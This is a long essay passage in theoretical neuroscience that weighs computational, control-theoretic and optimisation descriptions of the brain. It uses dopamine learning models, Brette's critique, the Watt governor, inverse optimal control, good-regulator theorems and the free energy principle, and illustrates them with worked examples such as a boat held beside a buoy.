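The researchers' statistical test was fairly easy to pass. They compared each neuron with eight measures of movement and shifted the records in time to find the highest correlation. An hour's recording contained about 120,000 data points, enough for a correlation below 0.01 to count as significant. The neurons they describe as strongly correlated with movement are better evidence. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that in more recent experiments, stimulation at natural levels didn't trigger movement but did reinforce behaviour. A change in gain also wouldn't explain why mice learn to press a lever for a burst of dopamine.

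Still, Yin's group was right that signals related to movement can be mistaken for reward signals. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) describes this ambiguity as a long-standing problem, because any particular dopamine signal might affect learning, movement or both. The action prediction error shows that a signal tied to movement can also be a teaching signal.

### Learning backwards from rewards

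In ANCCR, a newer rival to the reward prediction error model, dopamine helps animals learn what causes rewards. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes dopamine in this model as a signal of causal association rather than of error. When juice arrives, an animal that learns this way estimates how often a tone came before juice, rather than how often juice follows a tone. If juice follows every tone but half of all juice arrives without one, the animal's estimate is 50%, whereas an estimate of how often juice follows a tone would be 100%.

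The best evidence for this model concerns the speed of learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that how much animals learn from each reward increases in proportion to the time between rewards. The total time needed to learn was the same across a 20-fold difference in the number of experiences. By this rule, ten pairings of tone and juice at ten-minute intervals should teach an animal as much as 200 pairings at half-minute intervals, since both take 100 minutes. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the tone's value would reach 0.65 after ten pairings and almost 1 after 200.

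The standard theory of reward prediction errors could be adjusted by making the learning rate proportional to the interval, but nothing in the theory explains why it should be. In ANCCR, there is a reason for the learning rate to depend on the interval, because the memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the time between rewards.

Another test is harder to explain with a simple backward-looking account. If an animal has learned that a cue brings reward, extra rewards without that cue weaken the association. Qian and colleagues found that these extra rewards weakened it less when a different cue announced them. The original cue precedes the same share of rewards in both cases, so a simple backward-looking account would predict equal weakening. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may treat the two cues as partly the same,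 so that the second cue protects the association. This is plausible, since cues that precede the same reward often become partly interchangeable, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test.

The dispute matters for the optimisation view because, if ANCCR is right, dopamine activity is no longer direct evidence of an algorithm that reduces errors in predicted reward. Dopamine would still help the brain learn from experience.

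### Do many costs make one optimiser?

Even if Marblestone and colleagues are right that different parts of the brain lower different costs, it doesn't follow that the brain as a whole lowers the total of those costs.

Suppose two parts of a brain can each be in state A or state B. The first scores higher when their states match, and the second scores higher when they differ. Both start in A. The second switches to B, the first switches to B to match it, the second returns to A, and the first follows. Each switch raised the score of the part that made it, yet both parts are back where they started. No single score could have risen at every step, because it would have to be higher at the end than at the start, when both parts were in the same states.

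Engineers use a similar conflict to train some artificial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. Each network optimises something, but the system as a whole may not, even though it can be very useful. Researchers don't yet know whether areas of the brain conflict in this way.

The two learning systems in Greenstreet's mice seem to cooperate instead. One selects actions that bring reward, and the other learns to repeat the actions that the first selects often. Together they learn to collect water faster than the first could alone. But the two systems can also favour different actions. In the corresponding part of the primate brain, associations like those in the second system can last for more than 100 days without reward, so an animal acting on one would repeat its old behaviour regardless of what the reward system had since learned.

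Reward may not be a single quantity. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the brain learns separate values for different kinds of reward, such as food and water, and weights them by current need. Suppose one place has a value of 1 for food and 0 for water, and another has 0.2 for food and 0.8 for water. A hungry animal that gives food a weight of 0.9 and water 0.1 scores the places at 0.9 and 0.26. If it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the scores become 0.1 and 0.74, and it prefers the second place without learning anything new.

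At any moment, this animal has one score for each place and could choose the highest. We could also write a single larger function that takes hunger and thirst as inputs, and correctly summarise the animal's choices as always maximising it, although nothing in the animal would have to learn or store that function. This summary would fit the 2021 proposal by David Silver and colleagues that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Millidge and colleagues predict that individual dopamine neurons carry the errors for some kinds of reward more than others. Researchers could test this by recording the neurons while changing what an animal needs and keeping the rewards the same.

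## The case against all three descriptions

Engineers use the ideas of computation, feedback control and optimisation to design machines. In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette argues that these ideas fit the brain badly because nobody designed it.

Brette defines engineering as using knowledge to build something for a purpose, following a plan. Evolution involves none of these. Random changes arise, and those that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common. The brain grew from a single cell that divided many times, rather than being assembled from components like a radio, and each of its neurons is a living cell that has to keep itself alive. Brette therefore describes the brain as "a self-organized, developing community of living entities". In *Brains beyond computers* (2026), the abstract of a talk, he adds that this origin makes a considerable difference to how neurons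 work and interact.

That last step needs evidence, because things with different origins can work the same way. Some of Brette's evidence comes from an organism without a brain.

### A cell with two mouths

A paramecium is a single-celled pond organism that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs called cilia. When it bumps into something, the voltage across its membrane changes. If the change is large enough, the cell produces an electrical pulse much like a neuron's spike. The pulse reverses the beat of the cilia, so the paramecium backs away, turns and swims off. A touch on its rear shifts the voltage the other way and makes it swim faster.

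Genes specify a cell's proteins, but they don't fully specify how the cell arranges them. Two paramecia that join to exchange genes sometimes fail to separate, and fuse into a double cell with two mouths. In Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), an interview about the book, Brette describes how the double cell divides into more double cells, although it has the same genes as an ordinary paramecium. Experimenters have also reversed some of a paramecium's cilia, and the cell's descendants inherited the reversed cilia because new cilia line up with those already there.

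This is good evidence that the genome isn't a blueprint, but weaker evidence about how the paramecium steers. Brette accepts that one could measure the information in its pulses, but thinks this would be pointless because a researcher can watch what a pulse does to the cell's swimming. Being able to trace the causes directly makes a measurement in bits less useful, but not false.

### Does computing need stable symbols?

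Researchers still dispute whether brains compute at all. In December 2026 the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated the question in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* Brette's argument starts with people who calculated with pen and paper. Someone doing long multiplication has to write down intermediate results and read them again later, so the method would fail if the digits changed by themselves in the meantime.

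Electrical signals fluctuate, so engineers had to work hard to make them as stable as ink on paper. One solution was the flip-flop, a circuit that settles into either of two stable states and so can store one bit. A clock ensures that circuits pass on their states only after settling, so how the electrons moved before then doesn't affect the result. Brette says that neurons have no such protection, because their voltages never settle for long and they affect one another all the time.

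Gallistel, who argued that insects must subtract angles to navigate, also thinks brains need stable symbols, and concludes that neurons must store them in a durable molecule. Brette replies that a pattern can last while its material changes. Half the protein in a mouse's hippocampus, an area important for memory, is replaced in about a week. After four weeks only about a sixteenth of the original is left, but the neurons keep their shape.

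This is a good reply to Gallistel, but it weakens Brette's own argument. If living tissue can keep a pattern steady for years, it could presumably keep an intermediate result steady for a second. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* (Monaco and Hwang, 2022) also rejects the comparison with a computer, but it cites evidence from mice to humans that brain activity passes through discrete states. Brette allows that such states can emerge from fluctuating activity, but denies that the brain is made of them in the way a computer is made of flip-flops. How much of an animal's behaviour depends on those states is still a question for experiments.

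### Anticipation and posture

Brette thinks anticipation is the most important idea missing from theories of the brain. He defines prediction as saying what will happen, and anticipation as acting ahead of it. He objects that in many theories of the "predictive brain", the scientist rather than the animal makes the predictions.

Recent work on language illustrates the problem. Researchers had found that a mathematical description of a word could predict a listener's brain activity well before the listener heard it, and they took this as direct evidence that the brain predicts words. *eLife*'s *Language Models* describes a 2026 reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues, who found that the structure of language could explain the result. Neighbouring words are related, so when a listener hears "salt and pepper", the brain's response to "salt" will correlate with the description of "pepper"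 even if the brain predicts nothing. Listeners may still predict words, but this evidence can't establish that they do.

Posture is one of Brette's examples of anticipation. In *Mobility as the Purpose of Postural Control*, Le Mouel and Brette (2017) argue that people adjust their posture to be ready to move, whereas researchers usually suppose that the purpose of posture is to resist gravity and keep the body from falling.

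Suppose a 70-kilogram woman stands with her centre of mass 5 centimetres in front of her ankles. Gravity tips her forward with a torque of

70 × 9.8 × 0.05 ≈ 34 newton-metres

and her calf muscles must pull against it. She would need less effort if her centre of mass were directly above her ankles, where the torque is zero. But when she leans forward, she only has to relax her calves and gravity will start her moving. The same torque that looks like a threat to her balance gives her a push when she wants to walk. The University of Münster's *Neuromechanical control of mobility in a novel task* adds that children take several years to learn to lean first and then contract their muscles in the right order.

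If posture serves movement, people who fall often might be bad at preparing to move rather than at standing still. In a test described on Le Mouel's page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, elderly people had to step as fast as possible without knowing which leg they would need. Those with a history of falls took longer than those without, though they had done no worse in a task that required staying still. In a later study by Le Mouel, Brette and others, listed in the University of Münster's *Research Foci*, elderly people who fell often recovered their balance as well as the others when they could predict the disturbance and adjust their posture beforehand.

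These results support readiness as a purpose of posture. They are weaker evidence against engineering concepts, because Le Mouel and Brette later explained standing balance by saying that people adjust ankle stiffness and "sensorimotor gain" together. Gain is the strength of the response to an error, the G in the equation for the heated room. The University of Münster's *Neuromechanical control of standing balance* likewise proposes that people improve their balance by adjusting stiffness and feedback together. A control system can change its gain before a disturbance arrives, and a cost function can include a penalty for being slow to move. The posture research therefore corrects a mistaken view of what the body controls, partly by using control theory.

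### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave a simpler example of how something could behave intelligently without computing. Eighteenth-century factories needed steam engines to run at a constant speed, even though the steam pressure and the number of machines each engine drove varied. Van Gelder first imagined a computational solution, in which a device would measure the engine's speed, subtract it from the desired speed, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it and start again.

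James Watt's solution had no such steps. The engine turned a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the spindle turned faster, the balls swung outwards and the arms rose, which partly closed the steam valve and slowed the engine. When the engine slowed, the arms fell and the valve opened again. The arms move according to

θ″ = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

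where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ its rate of change and θ″ its acceleration. The spindle turns at speed ω, l is the length of an arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r measures friction. The first term is the outward effect of the spin, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. The arms stop moving when the first two balance, which happens when

cos θ = g/(lω²)

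If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns 60 times a minute, the angle is about 60 degrees. At 66 turns a minute, it is about 66 degrees.

Van Gelder denied that the angle represents the engine's speed. The angle matches the speed only once the arms have settled. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 60 to 66 turns a minute, the arms stay at 60 degrees for a moment. Meanwhile, the angle and the speed are affecting each other, with the angle acting through the valve. Van Gelder argued that the equations describe this mutual influence fully, so calling the angle a representation explains nothing more. He suggested that cognition might work in the same way.

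His example also highlights timing, which a computational description can leave out. Brette makes this point with a digital clock. The clock's calculation is just counting, and could equally be used to count cells under a microscope. The clock tells the time only because something physical ticks at a steady rate.

Even if the governor counts against computation, it can't count against control, because it is a textbook control system. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors helped to found control theory, and the words "governor" and "cybernetics" both come from the Greek word for a steersman. The controlled variable is the engine's speed, and a change in load is a disturbance. The governor also has the same flaw as the simple heating system. A heavier load requires a wider valve opening, so the arms must hang lower, which means the engine settles at a slightly lower speed.

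The claim about representation is also open to question. The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does stand for the speed, because the valve responds to the speed only through the arms. The delay isn't a strong objection, since a thermometer also lags behind the temperature. In the broad sense, then, the governor processes information. Van Gelder's example is convincing against the narrower claim that regulating something requires step-by-step operations on symbols.

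Monaco and Hwang object instead that the governor holds the engine at the speed that Watt and the engine's owners wanted, so its apparent intelligence is really Watt's. They argue that an agent must set its own reference values, and they use Powers's perceptual control theory to explain how. They therefore reject the description of the brain as a computer but still describe it as a control system.

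### What matters to a living thing

Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, say that the governor has no stake in the outcome. An organism constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, and it dies if it stops, so some conditions are good or bad for it whatever an observer thinks. Unlike a paramecium killed by a rise in temperature, a thermostat has nothing at stake when a room is cold, which is bad only for the thermostat's users. In a passage from her book *A Drive to Survive*, quoted in Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave also says that organisms are special because they are precarious.

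In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger and colleagues use a similar view of life to argue that cognition can't be wholly computational. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, but the world doesn't supply one. A woman reaching for a cup could consider countless facts, including the colour of the table, the hum of the fridge and the distance to the moon. A program could rank these facts by relevance if someone gave it a list of them and a ranking rule, but that person would already have decided what might matter. A second program to choose the list and rule would need its own list and rule. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms, even bacteria, must find what is relevant in a way that no algorithm can fully capture.

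One answer is that evolution can stop the regress. A paramecium has receptors for touch, heat, light and certain chemicals, so it never has to rule out the distance to the moon as irrelevant. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that what matters to organisms keeps changing, and that no list drawn up in advance would cover it all. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the process producing the changes can't be computed. Jaeger and colleagues offer a philosophical argument about relevance, not a proof comparable to Turing's that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Their argument is more persuasive as a criticism of how scientists use the three descriptions. A researcher who chooses the signals to measure, the variable to test or the quantity to minimise has often already solved the part of the problem that the animal had to solve for itself.

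### Does origin settle how a brain works?

Reviewers have mostly treated Brette's book as a challenge to theory. In *Nature*, Àlex Gómez-Marín praised it for challenging "ossified theoretical frameworks". Tim Crane wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that it argues powerfully that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer. In a Chinese review, *大脑是不是一台计算机* ("Is the Brain a Computer?", 2026), Wang Xie reports Crane's verdict but objects that the book's case is mainly theoretical, with little basis in experiments or engineering.

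Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2015), in *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)*, give historical support to Brette's suspicion of machine comparisons. People have compared the brain to a mill, a hydraulic system and other impressive technology of their day, and Barrett and colleagues see no reason to think that the computer is finally the right comparison. They add that computation has human intentions built into it. But some comparisons with machines succeed. The heart is a pump even though it evolved without a plan, and physiologists can calculate its pressures and flows with the same equations that engineers use.

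Optimisation doesn't need a plan either. Nobody designed the insect eye, yet Barlow's formula correctly predicted how its lens width grows with head size. Brette is right that evolution has no goal, but a researcher can measure how close an eye comes to a physical limit without assuming that evolution has one.

A system's origin can still be a clue to how it works. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure part of a chip. He scored random configurations by how well they told a low tone from a high one, kept the better ones, varied them and repeated this for thousands of generations. The resulting circuit could tell the tones apart without a clock. Some of its parts had no normal connection through which to affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. An engineer looking for the usual separation between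 logic and physics would have misunderstood it. The circuit supports Brette's warning that unplanned systems may not divide neatly into levels, but it also shows that an unplanned system can perform a task that most people would call information processing.

The idea that the brain is a community of living cells makes some predictions. For example, if neurons maintain themselves, they should respond to a change in their own activity even in a dish, where the response can't help any animal. Gina Turrigiano and colleagues found such a response in 1998. When they silenced rat neurons for two days, the excitatory connections between them grew stronger, and when they made the neurons more active, the connections grew weaker. A theory about what the brain computes would not have predicted this. But neuroscientists commonly explain it as negative feedback that keeps each neuron's activity near a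 set level, which makes the neuron a small control system.

Researchers who treat a person and a tool as a single system have made another prediction. Dobromir Dotov, Lin Nie and Anthony Chemero (2010) asked people to steer an object on a screen with a computer mouse, and interfered with the mouse for a few seconds. While the mouse worked, small variations in the hand's movement were correlated over long periods. The researchers had expected these correlations to weaken when the mouse failed, and they did. None of the three descriptions, in its general form, predicts this, although a disrupted feedback loop would also behave differently.

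The non-computational approach has the most difficulty explaining behaviour that concerns things that aren't present. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the philosopher Andy Clark considers some processes, especially those involving language, too "representation-hungry" to be explained only by how the senses and movement are coordinated. For example, someone who remembers on the way home that she is out of milk and turns back to the shop isn't responding to milk she can see or touch.

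## Whether the three descriptions are really rivals

Watt's governor is both a control system and, in the broad sense, an information processor. An even simpler machine fits all three descriptions exactly.

Imagine a boat with a motor that holds it beside a buoy. Let x be the boat's distance from the buoy, counted as negative on one side. At each step the motor moves the boat by u = −Kx and the current moves it by a random amount w, so

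next x = x − Kx + w

K is the fraction of the distance that the motor removes at each step. Each step also has a cost,

qx² + ru²

where q is the price of distance from the buoy and r is the price of effort.

This is a control system, with x as the controlled variable, zero as the reference value, w as the disturbance and K as the gain. To find the best gain, suppose that w averages zero and has a variance of 1. The average of x² then settles at 1/(K(2 − K)). Since u² is K²x², the average cost per step is

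(q + rK²)/(K(2 − K))

With q = r = 1, the cost is about 2.14 when K is 0.3 and 2 when K is 1. It is lowest, at about 1.62, when K is about 0.618. A motor that removes about 62% of the distance at each step is therefore optimal for this cost.

So far the motor has responded to the boat's exact position. Now suppose it depends on a sensor whose readings contain random errors, also with a variance of 1. A single reading is then unreliable, and the controller does better if it combines the reading with a prediction based on its last estimate and last push. If both kinds of noise follow a bell curve, the best combination is

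estimate = prediction + 0.618 × (reading − prediction)

The number is the same as before because equal noise in the current and the sensor leads to the same equation as equal weights on distance and effort. If the prediction is 2 and the reading is 5, the estimate is about 3.85. The motor then moves the boat by −0.618 × 3.85, or about −2.38, and the next prediction is 1.47. Each reading supplies about 0.69 bits about the boat's position beyond what the controller could predict, so the machine is an information processor too.

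Engineers have combined these ideas for decades. *Kalman 1960*, a history of the engineer Rudolf Kalman's work, credits him with major papers on estimation, linear systems and optimal control in a single year.

Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, taught engineers to combine information processing, optimisation and control by first estimating a system's state from noisy measurements and then using that estimate to choose the best correction.

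In Marr's terms, the cost function defines the boat's problem, and estimating and correcting are a procedure for solving it. But an engineer found the number 0.618, so the boat itself doesn't optimise anything.

A machine can also do the optimising itself and still fit the other two descriptions. The engineer Paul Werbos, who calls the brain an "optimization machine", proposed such a design in the early 1970s. His paper *Using ADP to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence* describes its three networks: one estimates the state of the world from the senses and predicts how it will change, a second learns the long-term value of each state, and a third chooses actions. The first network processes information and the third is a controller, so Werbos's label describes what the parts achieve together.

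### Running the problem backwards

Suppose a biologist finds the boat and measures its gain, but doesn't know the prices of distance and effort. The gain that minimises the average cost satisfies

q/r = K²/(1 − K)

A gain of 0.618 is optimal if distance and effort have equal weight. A gain of 0.1 is optimal if distance has about a ninetieth of the weight of effort, and a gain of 0.9 if it has 8.1 times the weight. Every gain between 0 and 1 is optimal for some pair of weights. If the biologist chooses the weights to fit the gain, she learns little by calling the boat optimal.

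In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which cost functions would make a given control rule optimal. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman answered this fully for linear systems with one control variable and a quadratic cost function. According to Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic (2024), in *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System*, Kalman asked whether every rule that stabilises such a system is optimal for some meaningful cost function, and showed that some are not.

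In the boat example, a gain of 1.5 makes the motor overshoot the buoy by half the original distance at each step, while a gain of 0.5 makes it stop short by the same amount. Both gains keep the boat equally close to the buoy on average, but the higher one incurs nine times the effort penalty. No positive weights on distance and effort could make it the better choice. The same argument rules out every gain between 1 and 2 as optimal, although all of them keep the boat from drifting away.

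Kalman's own test applies to systems that act continuously, and it would need changing for a boat that moves in steps. An engineer cuts the feedback loop, sends in a signal and subtracts what comes back. The result, as a proportion of the original signal, is called the return difference. A stable rule is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means that feedback must never increase the effect of a disturbance. Engineers can therefore measure a consequence of optimality without knowing what quantity the rule minimises.

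However, this depends on which costs we allow. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, prove that every linear rule that stabilises a system is optimal for some cost if the cost may include a term that multiplies position by effort. For example, a gain of 1.5 is optimal for the boat if each step costs

4.5x² + 4xu + u²

The middle term is negative when the motor pushes towards the buoy, so it lowers the total cost of pushing hard against a large error. Zanon and Bemporad sensibly use such cost functions to make a new controller imitate an old one that already works well. They also prove that infinitely many cost functions fit the same rule. A biologist would need some reason to think that this reduction really applies to an animal's effort.

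Researchers face this problem whenever they infer costs from the behaviour of an animal or person. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) explains that, for a broad class of noisy systems, the inferred cost is in general neither unique nor stable, so slightly different data can lead to a very different cost.

One remedy is to infer the cost in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose the biologist has inferred equal weights on error and effort from a gain of 0.618, and then fits a weaker propeller that halves the effect of each push. If something adjusts the boat to keep that cost as low as possible, the gain should rise to about 0.78. If the gain is fixed, it will stay at 0.618. If something restores the old speed of correction regardless of effort, the gain will double to about 1.24. Measuring the new gain could show any of these predictions to be wrong, and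 experiments on human movement use the same reasoning.

Werbos argues that brains can be optimisers even though humans do so many stupid things, because brains learn approximately optimal behaviour with limited computing resources. That is reasonable, but researchers then need to measure both those limits and the quantity the brain is supposed to minimise independently. Otherwise any mistake could count as the best that a limited brain could manage.

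### Must a good controller contain a model?

The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made a stronger connection between control and information in a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If they were right, a brain that controls its surroundings well must model them.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than their paper's title suggests. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it as a result about regulators that make the entropy, or unpredictability, of outcomes as low as possible and are also as simple as possible. For example, a shop awning should be out in sun or rain but can be in or out on dry, cloudy days. An awning that opened at random on those days would protect the goods as well as one that always stayed in, but would be needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always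 respond to the same state in the same way.

The awning's position is then a function of the weather, which is all "model" means here. The model can leave out a great deal, such as the difference between sun and rain, since the awning is out in both. In the same sense, the motor models the boat's position when it responds with −0.618x. The theorem doesn't require a part that predicts the weather or the current. "Good" also has an odd meaning, because it refers only to making outcomes predictable, and a regulator that reliably produced the same disaster would count as perfectly good.

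Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby didn't prove the claim in their title, since the needlessly complicated awning is also a good regulator. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires internal models, but denies that this shows consciousness or agency, since the same argument would apply to a thermostat.

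The internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, gives a more specific result. A heating system that keeps adding to its output until no error remains follows the rule

next output = output + g × error

When the error is zero, the controller's output stays the same from one step to the next. A constant disturbance follows the same rule, so the controller contains a copy of the rule that generates it. If the weather instead cools by one degree at each step, the copy no longer matches, and with g = 0.5 the room settles 2 degrees below its target. To remove that error, the controller needs a part whose output keeps rising at a steady rate even when the error is zero. To cancel a daily cycle exactly, it needs a part that oscillates once a day, as the clock in the hypothalamus does.

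*Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reviews how researchers have applied the principle to living things. But the principle has demanding assumptions, which *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The controller must eventually bring the system to its target and keep it there, and from then on it must run without responding to the system. The boat fails this second condition because the current never stops pushing it, so the motor has to keep reacting. Any controller that uses feedback to stay within a margin of error despite noise fails it too.

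A further assumption is that each state of the environment allows only one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to justify. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the combined system of environment, controlled object and controller, but not that it models the environment alone. Their "model" is a mathematical relation that an outside analyst describes, and it need not correspond to a separate mechanism inside the controller.

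Virgo and colleagues drop these assumptions and prove a more general theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states for ever. They show that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. For example, if a heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, and off only when the room is between 20 and 23, an observer can treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is in the first range and "off" as the belief that it is in the second.

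The theorem covers every good regulator, even a doorstop, which keeps a door where someone wants it. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with a detective's model, which changes with each clue. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. For the brain, the useful question is how much its internal states change with its surroundings and affect what it does, and we can't answer it with a general theorem.

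### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made the most ambitious attempt to unite the three descriptions. His free energy principle holds that systems which maintain themselves behave as if they were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, describe it as an upper limit on surprisal, which measures how improbable an observation is according to the system's model of the world:

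free energy = surprisal + error of belief

The last term is never negative and measures how far the system's current belief is from the best belief its model allows, given the observation.

The neuron that fires a burst for a light on the left is correct 90% of the time. If left and right are equally likely, a burst has a probability of 50% and a surprisal of 1 bit. An animal that still gave each side a probability of 50% after the burst would have a free energy of about 1.74 bits. Changing its belief to 90% left would lower this to 1 bit.

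Changing the belief can't reduce the surprisal itself. To do that, the animal has to act so that its observations are probable under its model. If the model assigns a high probability to a body temperature near 37 degrees, a fever is surprising, and sweating reduces the surprise. The expected temperature then serves as the reference value. If the boat's controller similarly had a model of x centred on zero, with variance v, surprisal would grow with x²/(2v), which has the same form as the penalty qx². A single calculation would then include beliefs, corrections and penalties.

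Uniting the descriptions in this way doesn't solve the inverse problem, because a researcher can choose v as easily as q to fit the boat's behaviour. A well-known objection is that an animal could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, silent room. Friston and others reply that an animal whose model predicts food and exploration would find the room very surprising. That answers the objection, but only by adding expectations that researchers must then establish independently.

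Beni and Friston accept that processes without goals, such as evolution and the weather, can also fit the free energy principle. They attribute goals only to systems that model the future consequences of their own actions. On this view, minimising free energy isn't enough to make something an agent.

Some critics have attacked the mathematics. Friston argued that a system's inner states will appear to infer what is outside if a Markov blanket separates the two. The blanket is a set of states, such as those of the senses and muscles, that make inside and outside statistically independent once their values are known. In 2021 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that papers had defined the blanket in ways that weren't equivalent, and gave counterexamples to a central step in the original argument. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied by clarifying which connections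 between states the argument allows, and by distinguishing exact from approximate inference.

Miguel Aguilera and colleagues then examined simple linear systems in 2022. They found that the principle's conditions held only for a narrow range of settings, a range that excluded the usual asymmetry between how an animal senses the world and how it acts on it. They also objected that the argument equated the average of a system's changes with the change in its average state. In reply, Conor Heins and Da Costa worked out when limited connections produce a blanket. Friston and colleagues have also restated the principle in terms of a system's whole path through time, which avoids some of the earlier assumptions.

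The replies state the principle more carefully and narrow its guarantee. Virgo and colleagues, who include Biehl, say their theorem arose partly from trying to remove the approximations in Friston's 2019 version. They see a resemblance between the two results but don't know whether there is an exact relation. Friston regards the principle as something like the principle of least action in physics, which experiments can't refute directly. Experiments can refute particular models built on it, so the evidence about brains has to come from testing those models.

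### What could make one description better?

If several descriptions fit, a researcher might still have good reasons to prefer one. In *How we ought to describe computation in the brain* (2010), the philosopher and engineer Chris Eliasmith argues for control theory over three alternatives: computational descriptions in Turing's sense, simple dynamical models of the kind van Gelder favoured, and statistical models. He thinks any of them could describe the brain. Noise limits how much information can pass between brain states, so even a machine with a finite number of states could reproduce what the brain does.

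He therefore judges them by their usefulness. A good description should connect easily with measurements, divide the brain into sensible parts and account for its variability. It should also identify mechanisms, so that researchers can predict the effects of intervening. He argues that computational descriptions do badly because neurons don't have obvious discrete states, and because brains don't separate memory from program as ordinary computers do. Control theory divides a system into a controller and what it controls, and engineers developed it to deal with noise.

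Statistical models can predict well without meeting Eliasmith's last requirement. People underestimate speed when contrast is low, which may be why they drive faster in fog. Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli inferred how likely people think different speeds are before they see something move, and used this to predict their judgements in many conditions. Eliasmith accepts the predictions but says they reveal little about the mechanism.

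His argument is strongest against the idea that the brain works like a digital computer. It is weaker as a case for preferring control theory to information processing in general, because his own approach includes representations that neurons encode and decode. He also argues that modelling single neurons as electrical circuits supports control theory, because both use the same mathematics. But those equations can also describe a circuit that does not keep any variable near a reference value.

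Eliasmith allows that other descriptions can be useful, but only as temporary steps towards a single account in terms of control. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is more doubtful that one account is enough. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that the brain is too complicated for anyone to understand without leaving most of it out, and that scientists choose what to leave out according to their purposes. A successful model shows that its simplifications serve a purpose, but not that the brain shares the model's structure.

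The reflex is one of Chirimuuta's historical examples. Sherrington learned a great deal by studying reflexes as separate units, yet he called the simple reflex "a convenient, if not a probable, fiction". She thinks comparisons with computers work similarly. They let a researcher study the operation a neuron performs and ignore the chemistry that keeps it alive. This is useful for some questions, but it can mislead researchers who forget what they have ignored.

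The choice between descriptions of the boat can depend on what they are needed for. Someone replacing its sensor needs to know how much noise the readings contain, and someone choosing its battery needs to know how heavily the controller penalises effort. But how the gain changes when the propeller becomes weaker doesn't depend on why someone is using the model. If the gain stays at 0.618, a model that predicts a rise to 0.78 is wrong about how the boat behaves, however convenient it was before.

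## What movement and motor adaptation show

Fitting the boat with a weaker propeller would show whether something in it re-optimises the gain, restores the old speed of correction or changes nothing. Researchers run similar tests on people by delaying the effects of their movements, pushing their arms with robots or changing what their muscles do, and then observing how they adjust.

### Acting on late information

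Sensory feedback always arrives late, which can make a control loop overshoot. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* reports reflex delays in walking animals ranging from 10 milliseconds in a shrew to 100 in an elephant.

Suppose the boat's sensor reports where the boat was two steps ago, and there is no current. If the boat has been sitting 10 metres from the buoy and the gain is 0.618, it moves to 3.8 metres away, then to 2.4 metres past the buoy, then to 8.5 and 10.9 metres past it. It keeps swinging about 11 metres to each side of the buoy, and any higher gain makes the swings grow.

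*Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* describes the engineers' classic remedy of making corrections weaker as the delay grows. With a gain of 0.14, the boat no longer overshoots, but it takes ten steps to get within a metre of the buoy. The controller can instead use an internal model. At the second step, the sensor still gives a distance of 10 metres, but the controller has already pushed the boat 6.2 metres closer. It therefore predicts a distance of 3.8 metres and pushes by only 2.4. The boat gets within a metre in three steps, as it would with no delay. The optimal controller in *Toward Neuronal Implementations of Delayed Optimal Control* similarly calculates each command to a muscle from the sensed force and its own two previous commands.

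The internal model can't predict a gust of wind, so feedback is still necessary. *Priors Engaged in Long-Latency Responses to Mechanical Perturbations* simulated a joint controller that ignored a 60-millisecond delay. It could make stable reaches but tended to become unstable when something pushed the joint. Making it rely less on sensory feedback kept it stable, but its corrections were then slower than people's, so this change alone doesn't explain how people respond to a push.

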